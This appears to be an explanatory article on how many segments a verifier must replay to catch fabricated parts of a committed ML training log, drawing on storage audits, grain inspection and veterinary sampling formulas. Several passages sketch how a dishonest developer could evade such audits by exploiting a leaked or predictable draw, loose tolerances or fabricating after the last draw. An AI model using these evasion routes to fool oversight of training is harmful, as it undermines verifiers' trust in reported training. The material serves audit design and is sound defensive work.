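# How many training segments to replay: sample sizes for catching fabricated parts of a committed training log

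## What is drawn, what is replayed and what counts as a catch

Sampled replay checks a developer's account of how it trained a machine-learning model. The developer keeps a training log of the model's saved states, the data used between them and the settings. A verifier, such as a regulator, a customer or another government, picks stretches of the log at random, reruns the computation and compares the results with the record. If the developer made up part of the log, the verifier catches it only if one of the chosen stretches is made up. The verifier therefore needs to know how likely that is and how many stretches to rerun.

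Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes combining inspections of AI chips with checks on training logs. It rules out repeating a whole run, which would take as much computation as the run itself, and instead uses a method that repeats only chosen segments. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government that repeated every run in full would have to spend as much on computation as all AI developers combined.

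### The log and its segments

Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many small steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of data and computes the direction in which the weights should move. An optimizer, a rule that usually keeps running averages of earlier moves, then sets the size of the change. Every so often the developer saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the optimizer's state. The verifier draws and replays segments, which are the stretches of training between neighbouring checkpoints.

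This kind of record goes back to *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), which aimed to let developers prove that they had done the work of training a model. Its log holds the training settings, the weights at a fixed interval, and a list and signature of the data points in every batch. A checkpoint has to contain the weights and everything else the next step depends on. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a system for auditing an outside provider's further training of a model, also stores the optimizer's running averages, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random-number generator and the place reached in the data. If the developer leaves one of these out, a replay can diverge from the original run even though the saved weights look plausible.

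Segment lengths vary. Xia and colleagues saved a checkpoint every five steps in a trial on a 7-billion-parameter model. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), a framework for verifying training runs in scientific work, used segments of 50 steps. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) published checkpoints of a language model taken 100 steps apart. Longer segments need less storage but more compute per replay.

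Neighbouring segments should share a checkpoint. In *OVIG* (2026), another system for checking outsourced training, the recorded end of each segment is also the recorded start of the next. If a developer skipped part of the run, the jump from a state that training produced to one that it did not must then fall inside a segment rather than between two. Without this rule, a developer could submit honest segments from one run and the finished model from another. Nguyen and colleagues concede that SciCheck, as they describe it, does not prevent this. Checking that the checkpoints match only requires comparing hashes, so a verifier can do it at every boundary and reserve the compute-intensive replays for the sample.

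### Fixing the log in advance

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same string. If the developer hands over the hash of a checkpoint first and the checkpoint later, the verifier can recompute the hash to see whether the file has changed. A log is committed when the developer has fixed all of it this way.

The developer can commit to all its checkpoints by publishing a single hash. In SciCheck, it hashes each checkpoint, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats until one hash remains, the root of a Merkle tree. To reveal a checkpoint later, the developer supplies it along with the few hashes on its path to the root. Shavit also uses the delay between hash and file for secrecy. The verifier at first receives only hashes, and the developer supplies the data and weights later, inside a computing cluster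 that both sides trust.

A matching hash shows that nobody altered the stored record after the developer committed to it, but only re-running the computation shows that the record was right in the first place (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Trusting What You Cannot See*). A developer can hash an invented checkpoint as easily as a real one, so a matching hash is not evidence of honest training.

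### Replaying a segment

To replay a segment, the verifier obtains the starting checkpoint, the batches and the recorded end from the developer, and checks them against the committed hashes. It then runs the recorded steps from that checkpoint, using the same batches and the recorded settings, and compares the resulting weights with those at the recorded end. A segment is fabricated if its recorded end does not follow from its recorded start, data and settings, and genuine otherwise.

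A segment is genuine here if the log records its training truthfully, even if the developer trained on harmful data. Xia and colleagues place that kind of poisoning outside the scope of their audit. Segments that follow a fabricated one can also be genuine. If a developer swaps in a doctored checkpoint and then truthfully records the training that continues from it, only the segment ending in that checkpoint is fabricated, although the doctoring may affect every later state.

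The comparison has to allow for rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision and round after nearly every operation, so the order of a sum can change its result. On a machine that keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each result rounds down, but adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101. Donaghy and colleagues explain that graphics chips split long sums across thousands of parallel lanes and that different chips combine the parts in different orders. An honest replay on another machine can therefore produce slightly different weights from those recorded.

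Most verifiers deal with this by setting a tolerance. Nguyen and colleagues measure the error of a replay as

$$e = \frac{\lVert \hat{w} - w' \rVert}{\lVert \hat{w} - w \rVert}$$

where $w$ stands for the weights at the start of the segment, $w'$ for the recorded weights at its end, $\hat{w}$ for the weights that the replay produced, and the bars for distance. The error is the gap between replay and record, as a share of how far the replay moved the weights. If the replay moves them a distance of 2 and ends 0.001 from the recorded end, the error is 0.0005, and the segment passes a tolerance of 0.01. A recorded end 0.5 away would give an error of 0.25 and fail. Jia and colleagues compared the plain distance with a limit instead, and Choi and colleagues divide it by the average of the replayed and the recorded movement. Whatever the formula, a tighter limit fails more honest segments and a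 looser one lets more fabricated segments through.

Other designs remove the rounding differences. Donaghy and colleagues force every supported machine to add numbers in the same order, so that a replay must match the record bit for bit. Xia and colleagues also require an exact match, but the replay must use the same type of chip and the same software as the original run. They object to tolerances because an adversary can hide small shifts inside the permitted margin. In their tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, deterministic training with its record-keeping took 13 to 50% longer than ordinary training. The choice of design doesn't change the sampling arithmetic, because each replay ends in a pass or a fail.

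### One failure rejects the log

Throughout, one failed replay rejects the whole log. SciCheck accepts a run only if the largest error among the drawn segments is below the tolerance. Jia and colleagues' procedure returns a failure at the first segment outside the limit. In a trial, Xia and colleagues planted three false entries in a log of 100 steps, and their verifier drew ten steps to check. The first seven passed. At the eighth, the logged size of the weight change was zero but the replay produced about 0.085, so the verifier rejected the log without replaying the remaining two.

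This rule makes it easiest to calculate the chance of failure first, because the verifier fails only if the sample contains no fabricated segments. Calculating the chance of success directly would require a separate count for samples with one fabricated segment, two, three and so on. The verifier therefore computes the miss probability, which is the chance that the sample contains no fabricated segments, and subtracts it from one to get the detection probability. The target confidence is the detection probability the verifier wants to reach, say 95%.

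The log has N segments, of which K are fabricated and n are replayed. The fabricated fraction is f = K/N. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) defines the equivalent of K for single training steps as the number of steps at which the recorded next state differs from what the declared training rule gives when applied to the recorded state and data.

If a log has 10 segments, 2 of them fabricated, and a verifier replays 3 different ones, then N = 10, K = 2, n = 3 and f = 0.2. There are 120 ways to choose 3 segments out of 10. A sample misses only if all 3 segments come from the 8 genuine ones, which can happen in 56 ways. If every sample is equally likely, the miss probability is 56/120, or about 47%, and the detection probability is about 53%.

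Counting the catching samples directly gives the same answer but takes more work. A sample with exactly one fabricated segment combines one of the 2 fabricated segments with 2 of the 8 genuine ones, so there are 2 × 28 = 56 such samples. A sample with both fabricated segments has room for one of the 8 genuine segments, which adds 8 more. That makes 64 catching samples out of 120, or 53%. With fifty fabricated segments, this method could require adding as many as fifty separate counts.

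Repeating the count for other values of n shows how detection grows in this small log.

| Segments replayed (n) | Possible samples | Samples that miss | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 20% |
| 2 | 45 | 28 | 38% |
| 3 | 120 | 56 | 53% |
| 5 | 252 | 56 | 78% |
| 7 | 120 | 8 | 93% |
| 8 | 45 | 1 | 98% |
| 9 | 10 | 0 | 100% |

A verifier with a target confidence of 90% would have to replay 7 of the 10 segments, which saves little work compared with replaying them all. Replaying 9 guarantees a catch, because only 8 segments are genuine.

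The verifier does not know K, the number of fabricated segments, so it has to choose the smallest number that would matter and use that in the calculation. The resulting chance of a catch is a minimum, because a log with more fabricated segments is easier to catch. Choi and colleagues accept that any check that uses much less compute than the original run will almost certainly miss a fake that differs from the truth in only a few data points. They prioritize fakes that change a substantial fraction of the data.

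### What the arithmetic assumes

The figure of 53% depends on four assumptions.

- The developer fixes the log before the verifier draws. Xia and colleagues write this condition into their detection formula: the set of bad steps must be settled before anyone generates the randomness for the draw. If the developer knows the draw while it can still change the log, it can train the drawn segments honestly and invent all the others, and the detection probability drops to zero.
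- The draw is uniform and unpredictable, so that every set of n segments has the same chance. Jia and colleagues did not draw this way; their verifier replays the largest weight changes in each pass through the data. If the developer can guess which segments the verifier favours, it can put its fabrications elsewhere, and the calculated detection probability is too high.
- A fabricated segment always fails when the verifier replays it. If the tolerance is too loose, or the developer has built a forged log to pass replay, the sample can contain a fabricated segment and still catch nothing.
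- An honest segment always passes. Liu and Sharma prove that their protocol always accepts an honest run, on the premise that replaying a step reproduces it exactly. If honest segments sometimes fail, the one-failure rule turns on honest developers: a 1% chance of a false alarm per segment, independent from one segment to the next, would reject about 10% of honest logs after ten replays.

Even a partial leak of the draw can help a developer avoid detection. In SciCheck, the developer commits its checkpoints one epoch (one pass through the data) at a time, and after each epoch the verifier announces which of its segments it will replay. The verifier chooses them using a number that does not exist until the developer has committed, such as the hash of the next block on a public ledger, so the developer cannot predict the choice. But the total number of draws is fixed, and Nguyen and colleagues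 acknowledge that once all of them have appeared, the developer can fabricate the rest of the run without risk. Jin and colleagues describe a subtler version, in which a client who starts auditing during training reveals how often it checks and which parts it tends to pick. They recommend waiting, where possible, until the developer has committed to everything.

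## A stored file of 10,000 blocks: drawing with replacement

Listing every possible sample works for a log of ten segments, but a log of 10,000 needs a formula. The simplest one appears in an audit of stored files. A customer who pays a storage provider to keep an archive is much like a verifier with a training log, because checking everything is impractical and the other side may have a reason to cheat.

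Ateniese, Burns and colleagues designed an audit for this situation in *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (2007) and worked out its detection probability in a longer journal version, *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession* (2011). In their main example, the provider has deleted or damaged 1% of a file's 10,000 blocks. A customer who checks 460 random blocks has a more than 99% chance of noticing.

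### What the storage audit checks

The customer cuts the file into blocks and computes a tag for each one from the block's content, its position and a secret. It uploads the blocks and tags, and may then delete its own copy of the file. To audit the provider, the customer sends it a fresh random key that determines which blocks to check. The provider combines those blocks and their tags into one short proof, which the customer checks using its secret. A provider that has lost any of the chosen blocks has almost no chance of producing a valid proof.

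Like a committed log, the stored file is fixed before the draw, and the provider can't predict which blocks the customer will pick. Ateniese and colleagues fold all 460 blocks into a single answer of 148 bytes, so an extra block adds little work. But a verifier who replays training has to re-run every drawn segment separately, so it is more important to know exactly how many draws are enough.

The 1% threshold makes sense for a provider that wants to resell the space, since deleting a few blocks would free almost none. A provider that wants to hide an accident may have lost only one block, and a sample of 460 out of 10,000 would include that block 4.6% of the time. Ateniese and colleagues therefore add redundant blocks to the file so that the customer can repair small losses. The provider then has to damage many blocks to do any harm, and sampling detects damage on that scale.

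A developer might invent segments to save compute, which requires inventing many of them, or to hide a single doctored checkpoint, which does not. Redundancy wouldn't help in the second case, because undoing the doctoring would mean repeating the training from that checkpoint on.

### Two bounds on the detection probability

Suppose that K of the N blocks are damaged and the customer draws n different ones. The first block is sound with probability (N − K)/N. If it is, N − 1 blocks remain, of which N − K − 1 are sound, and so on. The miss probability is the product of these chances:

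$$\frac{N-K}{N}\cdot\frac{N-K-1}{N-1}\cdots\frac{N-K-n+1}{N-n+1}$$

Each factor is slightly smaller than the one before, because every sound block that leaves the pool makes the damaged ones a larger share of the rest. Ateniese and colleagues use this to put limits on the product. If every factor were as large as the first, the miss probability would be too high, and if every factor were as small as the last, it would be too low. Subtracting from one gives

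$$1-\left(1-\frac{K}{N}\right)^{n}\;\le\;P_{\text{detect}}\;\le\;1-\left(1-\frac{K}{N-n+1}\right)^{n}$$

In the earlier log of ten segments with two fabricated and three replayed, the factors are 8/10, 7/9 and 6/8. Using the first factor three times gives a detection probability of 48.8%, and using the last three times gives 57.8%. The true value is 53.3%. The bounds are far apart because drawing three of the ten segments changes the remaining pool considerably.

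The bounds are much closer for the stored file. The first factor is 0.99 and the last is about 0.9895, so 460 draws give a detection probability between 99.02% and 99.21%. The exact value is 99.12%, so an auditor who quotes the lower bound understates it by only a tenth of a percentage point.

### The binomial formula and its inversion

The lower bound is also the exact answer for another way of drawing. Suppose the auditor returns each block to the pool before drawing the next, so that it may draw the same block twice. Every draw then has the same chance, 1 − f, of landing on a sound block, whatever came before. The draws are independent, so their chances multiply:

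$$P_{\text{miss}}=(1-f)^n$$

The number of damaged blocks in such a sample follows a binomial distribution, and this binomial formula gives the probability that the number is zero. With f = 1%, the miss probability is 99% after one draw, 90% after ten, 37% after a hundred and just under 1% after 460.

To find the sample size, the auditor chooses the largest miss probability it will accept, m, which is one minus the target confidence. It needs (1 − f)^n to be no larger than m. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − f) ≤ ln m. Since ln(1 − f) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

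$$n\ge\frac{\ln m}{\ln(1-f)}$$

The auditor rounds up, because rounding down would miss the target. For f = 1% and a target of 99%, the division gives −4.6052/−0.01005 = 458.2, so the auditor needs 459 draws. The 460 in the storage audit is one more than necessary.

Nguyen and colleagues apply the same inversion to training segments. If 10% of a run is fabricated, the verifier must replay 29 segments to have a 95% chance of catching it. Their verifier draws distinct segments, so the formula slightly overstates the chance of a miss.

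| Fabricated fraction (f) | Draws for 90% | Draws for 95% | Draws for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Raising the detection target adds fewer draws than looking for a smaller fabricated fraction. Going from 90% to 99% detection doubles the number of draws, because the logarithm of 0.01 is twice that of 0.1. Going from a fabricated fraction of 1% to 0.1% multiplies the draws by ten. A verifier that can make only a limited number of draws should therefore give more thought to the smallest fraction it needs to catch than to whether to aim for 95% or 99% detection.

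Grain inspectors use the same numbers. The US grain inspection agency, GIPSA (2000), published the formula for finding genetically modified kernels in a shipment, along with the three values in the bottom row of the table. *Sampling Plan and Test Protocol for the Semiquantitative Detection of Genetically Modified Canola* (Emslie, Whaites and colleagues, 2007) gives the same 95% and 99% figures for canola seed at 5, 1 and 0.1%.

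Emslie and colleagues' method relies on thorough mixing. They cite a study of large soybean shipments in which the modified beans were not randomly distributed, so a few scoops could easily miss them. A training log needs no mixing if the verifier draws every segment separately and at random, because each draw then has the same chance of picking a fabricated segment, wherever those segments are in the log.

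Replaying one long stretch would lose this advantage. Suppose that 100 consecutive segments somewhere in the middle of a 10,000-segment log are fabricated. A verifier that replays 459 consecutive segments from a random starting point overlaps them in 558 of 9,542 possible positions, so its detection probability is about 6%. With separate draws, the same amount of work would give 99%.

### Why the size of the log drops out

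The formula contains f and n but not N. A draw has a 1% chance of hitting a damaged block whether 100 blocks out of 10,000 are damaged or 10,000 out of a million. Ateniese and colleagues therefore give the same sample size, 460 blocks, for a 4-gigabyte file of one million blocks. That sample is 4.6% of the smaller file and 0.046% of the larger one.

A verifier can therefore check a longer run by replaying a smaller share of it. Replaying 459 segments takes 4.6% of the compute for a run of 10,000 segments, and 2.3% for a run of 20,000 segments of the same length. This holds only if f, the fraction of segments that are fabricated, stays the same. If the number of fabricated segments is fixed instead, f shrinks as the log grows, and the verifier has to replay more segments.

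Cutting the same run into shorter segments also raises N, but whether it saves work depends on how the developer cheats. If the developer fabricates a single continuous stretch covering 1% of the run, about 1% of the segments are fabricated whatever their length, so the verifier must sample 459 segments for a 99% chance of detection. That means replaying 22,950 steps with 50-step segments, but only 2,295 with five-step segments.

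Suppose the developer falsifies one isolated step in every 5,000. With 50-step segments, one segment in 100 is fabricated, and the verifier again replays 459 segments, or 22,950 steps. With five-step segments, one in 1,000 is fabricated. The verifier then needs 4,603 segments, or 23,015 steps, so using shorter segments doesn't reduce the number of steps replayed.

### The shortcuts 3/f and 4.6/f

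For small f, the logarithm has a simple approximation. Its series begins

$$\ln(1-f)=-f-\frac{f^2}{2}-\frac{f^3}{3}-\cdots$$

When f is 1%, the second term is 0.00005, so −f is close enough. The required number of draws is then roughly −ln(m)/f. For a 95% target, m is 0.05 and −ln(m) is 2.996, so n ≈ 3/f. For a 99% target, −ln(m) is 4.605, so n ≈ 4.6/f.

For a fabricated fraction of 1%, the shortcuts give 300 and 460 draws, each one more than the full formula gives. At 10% they give 30 and 46, while the full formula gives 29 and 44. The approximation gets worse as f grows, but 3/f never gives too few draws. 4.6/f can give slightly too few when f is below about 0.2%, because 4.6 is rounded down. At 0.1% it gives 4,600 draws instead of the correct 4,603.

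The two constants are easy to mix up. *Blockchain empowered Keyword Searchable Provable Data Possession for Large Similar Data*, a later storage paper, gives 300 blocks as enough for 99% detection when 1% of the data is corrupt. In a large file, 300 draws detect that corruption only about 95% of the time, so a cheating provider would escape about one audit in 20 instead of the one in 100 the customer expected.

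### What a clean sample shows

Suppose a verifier replays 299 segments and all of them match the record. If 1% of the log were fabricated, the probability of this result would be 0.99^299, or just under 5%, and it would be lower for any larger fraction. The verifier can therefore reject a fabricated fraction of 1% or more with 95% confidence.

Passing the audit doesn't prove that the fraction of fabricated segments is zero. A log with 0.23% of its segments fabricated would pass about half the time, and a log with one fabricated segment in 10,000 would pass about 97% of the time.

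Statisticians call the backward version of 3/f the rule of three. If an event never happened in n independent trials, the upper 95% limit on its probability is about 3/n. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a case in which 167 patients received a new contrast agent, a substance that makes tissue show up on scans, and none had a serious reaction. The rule gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the risk of such a reaction, which is twelve times the older agent's known risk of 0.15%.

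The same rule applies when the verifier tests its own equipment. The sample sizes in the table assume that every replay gives the correct result. Emslie and colleagues made the same assumption in their figures for seeds and checked part of it by experiment. They prepared 59 samples, each with one modified seed among 100, and their laboratory test gave a clear signal for all 59. Because 59 is the table's sample size for 5% at a target of 95%, they could say with 95% confidence that the test misses fewer than 5% of such samples.

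False alarms are a bigger problem in a long audit. With a 1% false-alarm rate per replay, a verifier would reject about 10% of honest logs after ten replays and 99% after 459. To reject fewer than 5% of honest logs after 459 replays, the verifier needs a false-alarm rate no higher than about one in 9,000. By the rule of three, showing this by testing alone would take roughly 27,000 honest replays without a failure.

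Even for bit-for-bit replay, trials alone can't yet show that the failure rate is low enough. Xia and colleagues exactly reproduced 2,100 training steps in one set of experiments, on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. If we treat those steps as independent trials, they only put the failure rate below about 0.14% per step. The stronger reason to trust exact replay is that the computation is deterministic by design.

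### Why 95% confidence is not a 95% chance of honesty

The 5% in the calculation is the probability of a clean sample if 1% of the log is fabricated. It is not the probability that a log with a clean sample is fabricated, which also depends on how common fabricated logs are.

Suppose a verifier audits 1,000 logs from developers it has good reason to distrust. In 800 of them, 1% of the segments are fabricated, and the other 200 are entirely honest. The verifier replays 299 segments from each log. All 200 honest logs pass, and so do about 40 (5%) of the fabricated ones, so about 83% of the logs that pass are honest. If only 100 of the 1,000 logs had been fabricated, the same audit, with the same detection probability, would have passed about 905 logs, more than 99% of them honest.

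The verifier's prior is the share of logs it assumes are fabricated before the audit. Some priors can make the 95% figure look like a statement about the log itself. Winkler and colleagues describe one that treats every fabricated fraction from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n clean replays, this prior gives a 95% probability that the fraction is below about 3/(n + 1), or 1% for 299 replays.

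But this prior is a strange starting point for an audit. It implies an even chance that more than half the log is fabricated. It also gives zero probability to the log having no fabricated parts, so no number of clean replays could make that probable. Winkler and colleagues argue for a prior that reflects what people know. For the contrast agent, a prior centred on the old agent's risk lowers the upper limit from 1.8% to 0.11%.

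A verifier that doesn't want to defend a prior can instead report that the audit found no fabrication, and that if at least 1% of the log were fabricated, an audit of this size would detect it at least 95% of the time.

### What repeated draws waste

The binomial formula allows the verifier to draw the same segment more than once. A second replay of a segment adds no information if replays are reliable, so some of the work is wasted. After n draws, any particular segment has escaped every draw with probability (1 − 1/N)^n. The expected number of different segments in the sample is therefore

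$$N\left(1-\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^{n}\right)$$

On average, 459 draws from 10,000 blocks reach about 449 different blocks, so about ten draws are repeats. In a file of a million blocks, 459 draws would include a repeat only about one time in ten. In a log of 1,000 segments, they would reach about 368 different segments, and the other 91 draws would be repeats.

Ateniese and colleagues assume in their analysis that all drawn blocks are different, and suggest randomly reordering the block numbers to guarantee this. They note that a practical system can tolerate repeats, which is reasonable when each block takes so little work to check.

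A verifier of training can skip replaying repeated draws. In the log of 10,000 segments, it would then replay about 449 segments on average and keep the 99% detection probability that the formula gives for 459 draws. Or it can keep drawing until it has 459 different segments, which raises the detection probability from 99.01% to about 99.11%. The difference is small here, but it grows as the sample covers more of the log. In a log of 300 segments, the binomial formula would still give 459 draws to catch a fabricated fraction of 1%, although 300 replays would cover every segment.

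## A log of 2,500 checkpoint transitions: drawing without replacement

Drawing each segment at most once saves the most work when only a few segments are fabricated, because the verifier then has to replay much of the log to have a good chance of finding one. A proposal from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, an early application of this arithmetic to neural networks, includes an example with 2,500 segments.

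*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020) proposes a way to expose poisoning attacks, in which someone slips crafted data into training to manipulate the model. The developer builds a hash tree over the network's design, the training settings, a hash of every training item and the checkpoints, then signs its root. Each checkpoint's entry holds the weights, the number of steps taken so far and a list of the items used to reach the next checkpoint. The verifier replays only some of the segments, which Berghoff calls transitions. The developer hands over the checkpoints and data for only those segments, so most of the training data stays private. The developer's main burden is storage. Berghoff estimates that a log of 2,500 segments for a network of about 130 million weights takes up to 2.5 terabytes, or twice that if it includes the optimizer's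 running averages.

### Counting the samples that miss

The earlier log of ten segments had 120 possible samples of three, few enough to count by hand. A log of 2,500 segments has about 10^105 possible samples of 50. The number of ways to choose n segments out of N is the binomial coefficient

$$\binom{N}{n}=\frac{N!}{n!\,(N-n)!}$$

where N! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to N. A sample misses if all n of its segments come from the N − K genuine ones, so the miss probability is

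$$P_{\text{miss}}=\binom{N-K}{n}\bigg/\binom{N}{n}$$

This is the hypergeometric formula. For the log of ten segments, it gives 56/120, as before.

The coefficients are too large to calculate comfortably, but most of their factors cancel. What remains is n factors above the line and n below it:

$$P_{\text{miss}}=\prod_{i=0}^{n-1}\frac{N-K-i}{N-i}$$

This is the product from the storage audit. If n is larger than N − K, one of the factors is zero and the verifier is certain to sample at least one fabricated segment.

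### Why the binomial sample size is always enough

Each factor in the product equals 1 − K/(N − i), so the first is the largest. Using it n times gives an upper bound, as in the storage audit:

$$P_{\text{miss}}\le\left(1-\frac{K}{N}\right)^{n}$$

The right-hand side is the binomial formula. The two sides are equal for one draw, and the hypergeometric value is smaller for two or more. A verifier that takes its sample size from the binomial formula and draws that many different segments will therefore reach its target. If the formula gives a sample size larger than the number of segments in the log, the verifier can replay the whole log.

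### Swapping the fabricated and the replayed segments

With the coefficients written out as factorials, the hypergeometric formula becomes

$$P_{\text{miss}}=\frac{(N-K)!\,(N-n)!}{N!\,(N-K-n)!}$$

Exchanging K and n doesn't change the chance of missing every fabricated segment. A verifier that replays 50 segments of a log with 5 fabricated ones has the same chance as one that replays 5 segments of a log with 50 fabricated ones.

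To see why, suppose the verifier marks its 50 drawn segments in the log of 2,500 and then looks up the five fabricated segments one by one. The sample misses if none of them has a mark. The first has no mark with probability 2,450/2,500. If so, 2,499 segments remain, of which 2,449 have no mark, and so on. This gives the same miss probability with five factors instead of 50:

$$P_{\text{miss}}=\prod_{i=0}^{K-1}\frac{N-n-i}{N-i}\le\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)^{K}$$

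The inequality follows as before, so the miss probability now has two upper bounds. Taking the logarithm of each and dividing by nK/N gives ln(1 − x)/x, where x is K/N for the binomial bound and n/N for the swapped one. By the series for the logarithm, this equals −(1 + x/2 + x²/3 + …), which falls as x grows, so the bound with the larger x is tighter. That is (1 − n/N)^K if the verifier replays more segments than the developer fabricated, and (1 − K/N)^n if it replays fewer.

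### The example of 50 replays

Berghoff supposes that the verifier replays √N segments and that the attacker has fabricated a tenth of that number. With N = 2,500, this makes n = 50 and K = 5. The exact miss probability is

$$\frac{2450}{2500}\cdot\frac{2449}{2499}\cdot\frac{2448}{2498}\cdot\frac{2447}{2497}\cdot\frac{2446}{2496}\approx 0.9038$$

The swapped bound, 0.98^5, gives 0.9039. The binomial formula, 0.998^50, gives 0.9047. Berghoff also simplifies the binomial formula to e^(−nK/N), which gives 0.9048. By any of these calculations, the verifier catches the attacker a little less than 10% of the time.

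A sample contains nK/N fabricated segments on average, which is 0.1 here. Under Berghoff's two rules, the average is 0.1 for a log of any length, because √N × (√N/10) is always a tenth of N. Replaying √N segments therefore leaves this attacker with about a 90% chance of escaping detection, however long the run.

### Searching for the smallest sample

A verifier can solve the binomial formula for n with a logarithm. In the hypergeometric formula, n sets the number of factors, so the verifier has to search for it. The search is simple because every additional replay lowers the miss probability:

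1. Choose the smallest K worth catching and the largest acceptable miss probability, m.
2. Start from 1 and multiply by (N − K)/N, then by (N − K − 1)/(N − 1), and so on.
3. Stop as soon as the product is m or less. The number of factors used is the sample size.

If 250 of the 2,500 segments are fabricated, the chance that a random sample includes none of them is 5.15% with 28 replays and 4.63% with 29. The verifier therefore needs 29 replays for at least a 95% chance of sampling a fabricated segment.

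For five fabricated segments, this method would take more than a thousand multiplications. The swapped product needs only five for each value of n, so it is quicker to guess a value and narrow the range. Replaying 1,250 segments gives a miss probability of 3.1%, which is lower than necessary, and replaying 625 gives 23.7%, which is too high. Halving the range between them repeatedly finds the answer in about a dozen trials. The miss probability is 5.02% with 1,125 replays and 4.998% with 1,126, so the verifier needs 1,126.

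Green's *A new web application for determining sample size in freedom-from-disease testing* uses a similar narrowing search for veterinary surveys. For a herd of 5,000 and an error-free test, the search finishes almost instantly on a laptop.

Repeating the search for other values of K gives the sample sizes for a 95% chance of detection in a log of 2,500 segments.

| Fabricated segments (K) | Fabricated fraction (f) | Draws by the binomial formula | Different segments needed | Share of the log |
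|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04% | 7,488 | 2,375 | 95% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 1,497 | 1,126 | 45% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 748 | 646 | 26% |
| 25 | 1% | 299 | 281 | 11% |
| 50 | 2% | 149 | 144 | 5.8% |
| 125 | 5% | 59 | 58 | 2.3% |
| 250 | 10% | 29 | 29 | 1.2% |

The two methods agree at the bottom of the table, so a verifier doesn't need the exact calculation there. The binomial formula is of little use at the top, where it gives a sample size of 7,488 for finding one fabricated segment in a log of 2,500. With five fabricated segments, the exact calculation saves 371 replays, about a quarter of the work.

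Even without repeated draws, finding a small fabrication still takes a lot of compute. Replaying 1,126 segments takes 45% of the compute used for the original run. A verifier with that much compute might consider replaying the whole log, which would take a little more than twice as much and make detection certain.

### A shortcut from veterinary surveys

Veterinarians, like nuclear inspectors, use similar formulas. A vet who wants to show that a herd is free of a disease can rarely test every animal. But infections spread, so if the disease is present at all, several animals probably have it. The vet decides on the smallest number of sick animals to expect and tests enough of the herd to find at least one. For this purpose, Martin, Meek and Willeberg (1987), in *Veterinary Epidemiology*, print an approximation that needs no search:

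$$n\approx\left(1-(1-\text{target})^{1/K}\right)\left(N-\frac{K-1}{2}\right)$$

They take it from a 1982 manual on livestock disease surveys by Cannon and Roe.

The approximation comes from the swapped product. Its factors have the form 1 − n/(N − i), and their denominators run from N down to N − K + 1. In Berghoff's example they are 2,500, 2,499, 2,498, 2,497 and 2,496. Let M be the midpoint of this range, N − (K − 1)/2, which is 2,498 here. Pair the factor whose denominator is M + d with the one whose denominator is M − d. Their product is

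$$\frac{(M-n)^2-d^2}{M^2-d^2}\le\frac{(M-n)^2}{M^2}$$

because taking the same amount off the top and bottom of a fraction smaller than one makes it smaller. Replacing every denominator by M can therefore only raise the miss probability:

$$P_{\text{miss}}\le\left(1-\frac{n}{M}\right)^{K}$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to one minus the target and solving for n gives the veterinary formula. The verifier rounds the result up, so the sample is never too small.

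For Berghoff's log, the formula gives 0.45072 × 2,498 = 1,125.9, which rounds up to the exact answer of 1,126. For 250 fabricated segments, it gives 28.3, which rounds up to 29.

Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, derived the same formula for election audits, where officials might have only a pocket calculator. They proved that the formula never gives too small a sample and that, for targets up to 99.75%, it exceeds the exact answer by at most three. Their table for 500 precincts covers eight values of K at targets of 95% and 99%. The formula matches the exact answer in 15 of these 16 cases and is one too high in the other.

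Rounding a sample size down can leave the detection probability below its target. Martin and colleagues consider a herd of 1,000 pigs, at least ten of which have a nasal disease if it is present at all. They give sample sizes of 258 pigs for a 95% chance of finding a case and 367 for a 99% chance. The second calculation comes to 367.4, so testing 367 pigs gives a detection probability of 98.99%, and reaching 99% requires 368.

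In the file of 10,000 blocks with 100 damaged, a customer aiming for 99% detection needs

$$(1-0.01^{1/100})\times 9950.5\approx 447.8$$

or 448 different blocks, instead of the 460 in the storage audit. The exact search also gives 448, as does Martin and colleagues' table for a herd of 10,000 in which 1% of the animals are sick. This is close to the 449 different blocks that 459 draws with repeats reach on average, since only the different blocks help to find damage. Rivest had based an earlier formula for election audits on that observation, according to Aslam and colleagues.

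For the log of 300 segments, where the binomial formula asked for 459 draws to catch a 1% fabrication, the veterinary formula gives 235.

### When a replay can overlook a fabrication

So far, a fabricated segment has always failed its replay. Veterinarians can't assume the equivalent, because a test can overlook a sick animal. APHIS's *More Information about the Animal and Premises Sample Size Tables*, guidance from the US agency for animal and plant health, uses a 2001 version of the formula by Cannon that allows for this. If s is the probability that a replay exposes a fabricated segment, then

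$$n\approx\frac{1-(1-\text{target})^{1/K}}{s}\left(N-\frac{sK-1}{2}\right)$$

With s = 1, this is the earlier formula. If a loose tolerance lets one in ten fabricated segments pass when replayed (s = 0.9), the verifier of Berghoff's log needs 1,252 replays instead of 1,126 for a 95% chance of catching at least one of five fabricated segments. If only one segment is fabricated, no sample gives a 95% chance, because replaying the entire log catches it only 90% of the time.

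Other books print a slightly different correction, which multiplies K by s throughout instead of dividing the result by s. Green tried that correction on a herd of 1,000 with ten sick animals and a test that detects 95% of them. The correction gave a sample size of 269.3, while the exact calculation gave 272. Cannon's version gives 271.3, which rounds up to the exact answer.

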